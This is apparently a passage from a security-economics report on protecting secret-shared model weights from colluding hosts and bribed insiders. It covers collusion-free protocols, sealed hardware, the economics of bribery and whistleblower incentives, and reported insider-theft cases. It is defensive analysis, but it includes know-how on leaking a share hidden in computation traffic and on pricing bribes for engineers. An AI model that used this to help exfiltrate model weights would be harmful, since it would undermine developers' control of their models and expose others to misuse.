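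Companies have used hidden signals without any cryptography. In an American spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, the telephone company US West ended its bids for two Iowa licences with the digits 378, the number of a Minnesota licence that it wanted a rival, McLeod, to stop bidding for. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) cites signalling in American spectrum auctions as a motivation, and warns that a carelessly designed cryptographic auction could give bidders a better channel than they already had.

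### Leaving only one acceptable message

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) gave the first general solution. It compares a real protocol with an ideal game in which each player is alone in a cage and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who run it can achieve nothing together that they couldn't have achieved from separate cages.

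The definition lets players agree on a plan before the game, signal through the moves the game allows, and share information afterwards. US West could therefore have made the same bids under a collusion-free protocol, because bidders were free to choose the last digits. An auctioneer can close that channel by accepting only round numbers.

The main difficulty is that secure protocols need random numbers, and nobody can detect a well-hidden signal in a random message. Lepinski and colleagues solve this by using up all the randomness before the game starts.

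1. The players jointly generate the keys and random numbers they will need. They can signal to each other at this stage, but they haven't seen any cards yet, so they have nothing to say that they couldn't have said beforehand.
2. Each player puts secret random strings for the others into sealed envelopes and lays them all on the table before anyone opens one. Each player combines the strings it receives into its own secret keys. Its accomplices can't know these keys as long as one of the senders is honest.
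3. During the game, all messages are public. Each player computes its messages from the secrets fixed earlier and proves that it has done so. For any given move, only one message passes the check, and the honest players stop the game if they see any other.

The proofs in the last step must also leave the prover no choice. In ordinary zero-knowledge proofs the prover picks fresh random numbers, so Lepinski and colleagues use a kind with only one valid proof for each statement.

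They also prove that some private physical channel, such as the envelopes, is necessary. In their example, a dealer secretly shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, and player 2 guesses the second. If the players are in separate cages and player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card from that guess and is right only half the time. If public encrypted messages replace the dealer, player 1 can tell player 2 before the game which keys it will use. Player 2 can then read player 1's cards, and both always guess correctly.

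This method suits running a language model better than it suits poker in one respect. Hosts carry out a fixed calculation instead of choosing moves, so a protocol could in principle dictate every message. But the definition covers only groups that leave out at least one player. If rebuilding the model takes all three shares, the threat is all three hosts colluding, so the developer would have to take part as the honest player who checks the messages. Lepinski and colleagues also acknowledge that players could still signal by timing their messages, winking or coughing.

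### A mediator that re-randomises the traffic

Alwen, shelat and Visconti took the opposite approach and added randomness. In their mediated model, the parties can communicate only through a mediator, which scrambles their messages enough to destroy any hidden signal. If host A sends the number 46 as a signal, the mediator might add a random number, such as 71, keep the last two digits and pass on 17 to host B, then adjust the rest of the calculation to compensate. Whatever A chose, the number B receives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99.

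The 2008 protocols handle only two basic tasks between two parties. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to any calculation among any number of parties. Its protocol runs an ordinary secure computation through the mediator.

1. When a party is due to send a message, it carries out a small joint computation with the mediator. The mediator learns the message and receives the party's signature on it.
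2. The mediator sends each of the other parties a commitment to the message, which is a digital sealed envelope that fixes the contents without showing them. It seals each copy with different random numbers, so the parties can't find a signal by inspecting the envelopes.
3. The parties use these sealed messages as inputs to later computations with the mediator. At the end, each party learns its own result and nothing else.

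A party could also signal by choosing when to quit. In the 2008 model, a party in a 1,024-round protocol could convey about 10 bits this way. The 2009 protocol reduces this to one bit. If a party quits, the mediator keeps sending dummy messages in the same kind of envelope, so the others learn only at the end that somebody quit.

If the mediator is dishonest, colluders can use it to talk freely, but the honest parties' inputs remain secret and nobody can falsify the result, as in ordinary secure computation. These protections hold only if the parties can reliably recognise each other's keys. Otherwise, a dishonest mediator could split them into groups that unknowingly run separate computations.

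Alwen, shelat and Visconti suggest that a regulator could mediate an auction, since it already wants to prevent collusion. For hosting, the obvious mediator is the developer, which already has the weights. But the developer would have to handle all the traffic between the hosts, about 2.1 gigabytes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and perform a joint computation for every message. If rebuilding the model takes every share, a developer willing to run machines on that scale would do better to keep one of the shares itself.

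### When colluders already have another channel

A collusion-free protocol can become unsafe when the parties have even a narrow channel outside it. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows this by adding a mailbox to a collusion-free protocol. One party leaves a 256-bit message with the mediator and receives a random 128-bit password. The mediator gives the message to a second party only if that party supplies the password. The protocol is still collusion-free, because a second party with no outside channel has almost no chance of guessing the password. But if the first party can send the 128-bit password through an outside channel, the second can use it to get the 256-bit message, which is twice as long as what the channel carried.

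A larger mailbox could allow much more damage. A 128-bit password is only 32 hexadecimal characters, so one host could release an entire share by reading the password to another host over the telephone.

Alwen and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, collusion preservation. If dishonest parties can exchange c bits through outside channels, a collusion-preserving protocol lets them achieve nothing more than they could with those c bits and the trusted dealer of the ideal game. The older definition is roughly the case where c is zero. Because the new definition accounts for outside channels, designers can also safely combine several protocols, even though each may act as such a channel for the others.

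A communication system that can support every such task provably needs three properties. It must isolate the parties at least as well as the ideal game does. It must generate its own random numbers, because the parties could agree on theirs in advance. And the designer must be able to program it for the task. A mediator has all three, but ordinary networks and public broadcast channels don't.

### Trusted devices in place of the mediator

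*Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the mediator with a public broadcast channel and tamper-resistant devices called hardware tokens. Lu (2022) gives a fuller account in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms*. Each party gives its input to its own device, which encrypts and signs it. One party collects all the encrypted inputs and feeds them to its device, which decrypts them, calculates the results and encrypts these for the others.

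The devices choose all the random numbers and hide them from their owners. Each device also refuses to process the same session twice, because otherwise a party could try several inputs and send the one whose encrypted form began with the digits it wanted to signal. A party can still broadcast "let's collude" in plain text, but everyone will see who sent the message and that it lacks a valid signature.

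The proof of collusion preservation assumes that nobody quits or sends an invalid message. Lu gives the example of a poker player who quits whenever it holds the three of spades, so an accomplice can infer from continued play that the player doesn't hold that card. Financial penalties are meant to prevent this. Each party pays a deposit d, and all the deposits are returned only if every party agrees. Signalling is unprofitable for t colluders if their combined deposits, td, exceed their gain.

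This scheme needs at least one honest party to withhold its agreement, but that party then loses its own deposit too, so Lu points out that it would be better off ignoring the cheating. If all three hosts collude, nobody objects unless the developer also has a vote. Hosts that pool their shares outside the protocol send no invalid messages, so the penalty would never apply to them.

In the simplest version of the protocol, one device sees every input. A host's device would contain the whole model, so splitting the weights would achieve little. A second version is closer to secret-shared hosting, because each device performs only its own party's part of an ordinary secure computation. In this version, honest parties' inputs stay secret even if the devices' keys leak.

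### Why hosts could still pool their shares

Collusion-free protocols suit poker because a player's cards matter only during the hand. A host, however, keeps its share of a model's weights after a query ends, and the share remains just as useful. The definition by Lepinski and colleagues allows players to exchange information afterwards, so hosts could pool their shares then. A service could therefore satisfy the definition for years even if its hosts had done so after the first day's queries.

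Collusion preservation doesn't help either. It limits hosts to the collusion that their outside channels allow, and three companies can easily exchange a few portable drives. Lu notes that private phone calls between players are enough to make collusion unavoidable in online poker. Companies that host models also have network links, shared customers and staff who know each other.

These protocols could still make a conspiracy harder to start. If hosts can't signal through the service, they have to use telephones, email or meetings, which leave records and witnesses. A mediator could also keep the hosts from learning who their partners are. In one version of the 2009 protocol, the parties receive only sealed copies of each other's public keys, so they can't base their plans on each other's identities.

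Suppose a developer secretly picks three hosts from ten companies, and one of the three wants to find the other two. If it approaches the remaining nine companies in random order, it will contact 6.7 of them on average to find both. If each approach has a 5% chance of leading to a report, the host has about a 29% chance of being reported, compared with about 10% if it already knew its partners and contacted only them. In practice, few companies have enough machines to host a leading model, and the industry would probably notice which of them had won the contracts.

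### Sealed hardware and isolated sites

A developer can come closer to the assumptions of these protocols by never letting a host see its own share. The host would install trusted hardware that can prove to the developer which program it is running. The developer would encrypt the share so that only that device could read it. The program would use the share in the joint computation but have no command to export it. In the protocol of Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, each party chooses its own input and gives it to the device, so a developer would have to change this step to load the share directly.

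Physical isolation is another option. Alwen and colleagues describe an auction that Maccabi, an Israeli health fund, held for insurance companies. The bidders sat in separate rooms at the fund's offices without phones, and an auctioneer carried news and bids from room to room. A developer could similarly place each host's machines in a guarded building, check everything that left it, and allow only one network connection, to a relay the developer controlled.

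If a host in an isolated building still controls its software, its best way to leak a share is through the protocol's own messages. A strict limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights from an ordinary model service very slow, because the service sends out only a few bytes per token. A limit alone can't protect a secret-shared model, because its hosts have to exchange gigabytes for every token, and a share could be hidden in that traffic.

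In PUMA's arrangement with a model of 7 billion weights, a colluding host needs 56 gigabytes from one partner. Each token takes 164 seconds and requires 2.1 gigabytes of traffic. If each host sends a third of this, the time needed to pass the 56 gigabytes depends on how much of the traffic can carry hidden data.

| Hidden data | Amount leaked per token | Time to leak 56 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in 64 | 11 megabytes | 10 days |
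| One bit in 1,000 | 0.7 megabytes | 5 months |
| One bit in a million | 700 bytes | 416 years |

A rate of one bit in 64 would mean altering the last binary digit of every number sent. This would barely affect the model's answers in many of the additions and multiplications, but it would disrupt the comparisons, so the actual rate would be lower. Faster protocols would also leak faster. At 1.64 seconds per token, the five months would shrink to a day and a half. A protocol that checks or re-randomises every message would therefore provide real protection inside isolated sites.

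### Whether a developer should rely on isolation

Isolation works even when collusion can't be detected, because a host that can't read its share has nothing to pool. Fines and lost contracts deter hosts only if there is some chance of discovery. Splitting the model across different chip designs also limits the damage from a hardware flaw. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of breaking any given design while the model is still valuable. Their chance of getting all three shares is 10% if the three hosts use the same design, but 0.1% if the designs are unrelated.

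However, the hosts own the buildings and the machines and would have years to work on them, whereas Maccabi had to isolate its bidders only for the length of an auction. Alwen, shelat and Visconti mention attackers who have reconstructed a computer screen from its reflection on a wall and overheard conversations by measuring the vibration of window panes. In 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted hardware with a memory probe costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a host always has. If the developer posts guards, a state with authority over the host can order them out of the building.

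Another objection is cost. A developer that trusts sealed hardware can run the whole model inside it, which costs far less than secret sharing. Using both makes sense only if the developer expects some devices to fail but doubts that all of them will. Few developers would now pay that much for the extra protection.

Sealed devices may be more useful for supporting penalties than for replacing them. In the earlier example of secret internal use, the chance of discovery was 2%, so deterring a host took a loss of $25 billion. If opening a device leaves marks that an inspector can find, the host risks discovery before it has used the model. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% would reduce the required loss to $2.5 billion.

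## Why a firm's incentives may not bind its employees

A hosting company can lose billions if investigators trace a leak to it. Its owners bear most of that loss, but its engineers and managers, who don't pay the company's fines, decide whether to steal its share. Economists call this conflict a principal-agent problem. It is missing from the analysis so far, which treats each host as a single decision-maker.

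### The price of an employee

Suppose a buyer offers an engineer a bribe B for a copy of the host's share. Let x be the chance that investigators catch the engineer, and J everything the engineer would then lose. An engineer who cares only about the average payoff refuses if

B ≤ xJ.

This condition has the same form as the host's, V ≤ pL, but the amounts are far smaller. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and could earn only $200,000 after a conviction would lose $300,000 a year. Over 15 years, that loss is worth $2.1 million today. If fines, legal fees and lost savings add $0.9 million, and the engineer would pay $2 million to avoid prison, J is $5 million. The table compares this engineer with a very large host, using the low estimate of the host's loss.

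| | Host | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after discovery | $19 billion | $5 million |
| Chance of discovery | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lowest price for one share | $5.7 billion | $1.5 million |
| Lowest price for three shares | $17.1 billion | $4.5 million |

A buyer who values a sole copy at $3 billion can't afford to bribe the three companies, but bribing one engineer at each costs 0.15% of that amount. If copying leaves almost no trace and x is only 0.02, each engineer's price falls to $100,000. These prices apply only to engineers who would accept a bribe at all, and the buyer has to find such an engineer at every host.

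The host's loss L doesn't appear in the engineer's condition, so doubling the host's fine doesn't change the lowest bribe the engineer would accept. Paying staff in the company's stock raises that bribe only slightly. If the stock falls by 2%, an engineer who holds $2 million of it loses $40,000, which adds $12,000 to the bribe at x = 0.3.

Penalties on the host can still work indirectly, by giving it a reason to guard against its own staff. Suppose better controls cut the yearly chance of an insider theft from 2% to 0.5%, investigators trace 30% of thefts, and a traced theft costs the host $6 billion. The controls save the host an average of $27 million a year. American courts generally hold a company criminally responsible for an employee's act only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A bribed engineer acts for the buyer, so the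 developer should write the host's liability for insider theft into the hosting contract.

Managers can also steal for the company without its owners' consent. The head of a research division might expect a $5 million bonus if a stolen model improves the division's products. If J is $5 million and x is 0.3, the theft is worthwhile for the manager even if the host's board would reject it as far too risky.

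Splitting the weights protects only the copies that the hosts hold, so the developer's own staff may still be able to reach the complete model. An attacker could then bribe one of them instead of three engineers, which may be cheaper.

### Requiring several people for each share

A host can prevent anyone acting alone from copying its share. For example, it can encrypt the stored share and use secret sharing again to split the key among its employees.

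Suppose a buyer approaches employees one at a time. Each has a 20% chance of accepting and a 5% chance of reporting the offer, and otherwise declines and stays silent. The buyer then has an 80% chance of gaining each recruit before anyone reports (0.2 out of 0.25). After the theft, each recruit has a 10% chance of exposing the whole group, through a mistake or a confession. The last column of the table shows how much a buyer would have to lose from a report to be deterred, if the buyer values the weights at $3 billion and pays the bribes only after everyone has agreed.

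| Employees needed at each host | Recruits in total | Lowest total bribe | Chance of recruiting everyone before a report | Loss from a report that deters the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $4.1 million | 51% | $3.1 billion |
| 2 | 6 | $14 million | 26% | $1.1 billion |
| 3 | 9 | $28 million | 13% | $0.46 billion |
| 5 | 15 | $60 million | 3.5% | $0.11 billion |

The total bribe grows faster than the number of recruits, because each recruit runs a greater risk in a larger group and wants more money. But even $60 million is only 2% of the model's $3 billion value. Needing more recruits protects the weights mainly because any of them may report the offer. A foreign state that loses little from a failed attempt might still try, since a 3.5% chance of getting the model is worth about $100 million.

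A buyer that approaches an average of four employees for each recruit may run out of people to ask. If it needs five recruits at each host, it approaches an average of 20 employees there. A host that gives only ten people access may not have enough willing employees.

These figures hold only if every way of obtaining the share requires several people. An administrator who can change the software that computes with the share may be able to copy the share without help, and a colleague who is supposed to review changes may approve them without reading them.

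### Pay, deposits and monitoring

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a pay scheme to keep officials from taking bribes. Each official would pay an entrance fee on joining, receive a salary premium roughly equal to the interest on the fee, and get the fee back as a pension after an honest career. An official who takes a bribe risks losing both the premium and the pension, and the pension is still at risk in the final year.

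Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, put this reasoning into a simple model. A worker who is caught cheating loses the wage w and a deposit b, then earns r elsewhere. If cheating is worth 1 to the worker and the employer detects it with probability p, the worker stays honest when

p(w + b − r) ≥ 1.

An employer would spend least by paying the market wage, spending nothing on monitoring and demanding a deposit of at least 1/p, but hardly any employer does this. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and Bank of America spent about $1 million a year monitoring the 3,500 employees of its credit card division.

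Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations. Workers may lack the cash for a deposit, or fear that the employer will invent a reason to keep it. Giving forfeited deposits to charity wouldn't remove this fear, because the employer could still threaten forfeiture to demand longer hours. They found two other explanations more plausible, namely that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale.

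Deposits work even less well for model weights, because the bribe can be large. To be deterred from taking a $10 million bribe at x = 0.3, an engineer must stand to lose $33.3 million, which is $28.3 million more than the J in the example. Few engineers could deposit the difference. The host could instead pay a premium of $3.15 million a year, which is worth $28.3 million today if the engineer expects to keep the job indefinitely. For ten people with access, this would cost about $31 million a year, or 16% of the host's profit from the contract.

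A buyer can outbid such premiums fairly cheaply because it pays only the people it recruits, and only once. Each extra $1 million it offers raises the premium the firm must pay by $370,000 a year for every person with access.

A host should withhold deferred pay for some time after an employee loses access to the share, since the employee may have copied it earlier. Two years would cover most of the model's commercial life. Clawbacks, which make employees return money they have already received, are weaker because an employee can spend the money or leave the country. The clawback rules that American stock exchanges adopted in 2023 cover executives' bonuses after accounting errors, so a host would need its own contract terms for engineers. Employment law may limit these terms.

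Monitoring raises x. Doubling x from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the lowest price the engineer would accept, from $1.5 million to $3 million, with no increase in pay. An alarm for large transfers might catch somebody copying a 560-gigabyte share, but somebody copying it slowly could hide the transfer in the traffic of the joint computation. Monitoring also gives colluders a reason to bribe the people who run it.

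### What insiders have done

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that a Chinese company had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and that Ding later founded a company in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

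Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. An engineer who expects a similar sentence will put J well below what the legal maximum suggests. But the judge had called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The defence also argued that Ding never used or sold the files. An engineer who sold a share might receive a harsher sentence.

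Other sentences vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files on missile detection and related technologies, received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a defendant who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs served no further time.

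Ding's files were useful on their own, unlike a single share. Governments can also punish the organisations behind an insider. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the United States imposed sanctions in October 2026 on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including Ding's company and an investment firm. Such sanctions increase what a buyer loses if an attempt fails.

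The Twitter case is closer to what a host would face from a state. Prosecutors said that Saudi Arabia recruited two employees in 2014 and 2015. One of them, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, then left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. In 2022, a jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which included the value of a luxury watch. That sum is far below the $1.5 million in the example. Alzabarah's departure shows that a state can also reduce J by offering its recruits a refuge.

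A bribe to an insider can be small compared with the damage it does to the company. In May 2025, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid overseas support contractors for data on about 69,000 customers and then demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused and expected the theft to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. A customers' lawsuit alleges that one contractor received $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. Indian police arrested a former support agent that December. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because an insider could not copy a share of a large model by photographing it.

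A scheme at AT&T was technically closer to copying a share, because the insiders installed malicious software. Between 2012 and 2017, Muhammad Fahd bribed call-centre staff so that customers could unlock their phones without AT&T's permission. One employee received $428,500. AT&T put its losses at more than $200 million, and a court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison. But some employees refuse bribes. In 2020, a Tesla employee reported a Russian visitor's offer of $1 million to install malicious software.

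In the latest case at an AI developer, OpenAI found a recorder behind a television on September 30, 2026, and the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, the following week, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and that his trial starts on January 20, 2027. In November, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

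OpenAI saw no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, so the case is mainly relevant to monitoring. According to the complaint, security footage showed the engineer near the restricted room about six times in September, and a camera OpenAI later installed recorded a visit to the device. A host could also use cameras to monitor its machine room, but they wouldn't show an engineer copying a share over the network.

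Statistics on insider incidents don't measure how often staff take bribes. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches attributed 35% to people inside the organisation, but most of those were mistakes. The cases above show how cheaply a buyer can recruit one insider, but none required insiders at several companies to act together, so they don't show how easily a buyer could recruit three.

### When management needs its staff to keep quiet

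A theft that management orders faces the opposite problem, because the people who carry it out can report it. Suppose 20 people know about the theft and each has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

| People who know | Exposure within one year | Exposure within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
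| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |

In the earlier example of secret internal use, it took a $25 billion loss to deter a host. If the chance of discovery rises from 2% to 33%, a $1.5 billion loss is enough. But a host needs only a few people to copy and combine the shares, and the researchers who later use the model may believe the company has licensed it.

Assuming that employees decide independently whether to report probably exaggerates the risk of exposure. Managers can choose people they trust, and staff in the same workplace share the same loyalties and fears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the workplace would ever report, and that otherwise each person has a 4% chance of reporting each year. Each person's average yearly chance is still 2%, but the chance of exposure falls from 33% to 28% in the first year and from 70% to 46% over three years.

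People may also wait for somebody else to report. Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone wants the theft to stop, but reporting harms the person who does it half as much as stopping the theft benefits them. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that somebody reports is 75% with two people and 52% with 20. Rewarding the first person to report gives people a reason not to wait.

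Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator (7%). In healthcare, where employees are more likely to qualify for a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other features of the industries, which suggests that rewards motivate employees to expose fraud.

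These percentages cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't give the chance that an employee will expose a fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. The estimate is based on the unusual scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had exposed 43% of the frauds its members investigated, and employees supplied about half of those tips. Fewer employees may know about a theft of weights, since a few engineers can carry it out, whereas false accounts pass through many departments.

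### Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers

Employees who report their company often harm their careers. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the named employee whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. If an engineer has an 82% chance of losing $2.1 million in income and a 50% chance of proving the theft, a reward paid only on proof has to exceed about $3.4 million to offset the expected loss.

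Developers can afford much more than that. Successful whistleblowers in the sample who sued over frauds against the government collected $46.7 million on average. If a developer offered $50 million to the first employee to prove a theft, a host might have to pay up to $1 billion to keep 20 people quiet, which is its entire gain in the running example. But the developer should refuse to reward anyone who started the theft. Otherwise, engineers from each host could pool the shares, blame management and collect the reward.

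Public programmes that reward whistleblowers are poorly suited to weight theft. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law, such as hiding a theft from investors. In 2024 the Justice Department started a reward scheme for reports of corporate crime, but its 2024 and 2025 lists of eligible offences don't include trade-secret theft.

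Legal protection is somewhat broader. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees report a suspected crime by disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing staff who report certain frauds, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its protections led more employees to report fraud.

Some defences against bribery make whistleblowing less likely. A host that limits access to three people has fewer potential witnesses. High pay also discourages whistleblowing, because an engineer who earns an extra $3.15 million a year has more to lose by reporting the employer. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those granting more were less likely to face whistleblowers.

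A developer can reduce this conflict by having an independent trustee hold the engineers' deferred pay. The trustee would withhold the pay from an engineer who leaked a share but give it in full to one who reported management. The developer could also have outside auditors check the access logs, which would add potential witnesses without letting more people reach the share.
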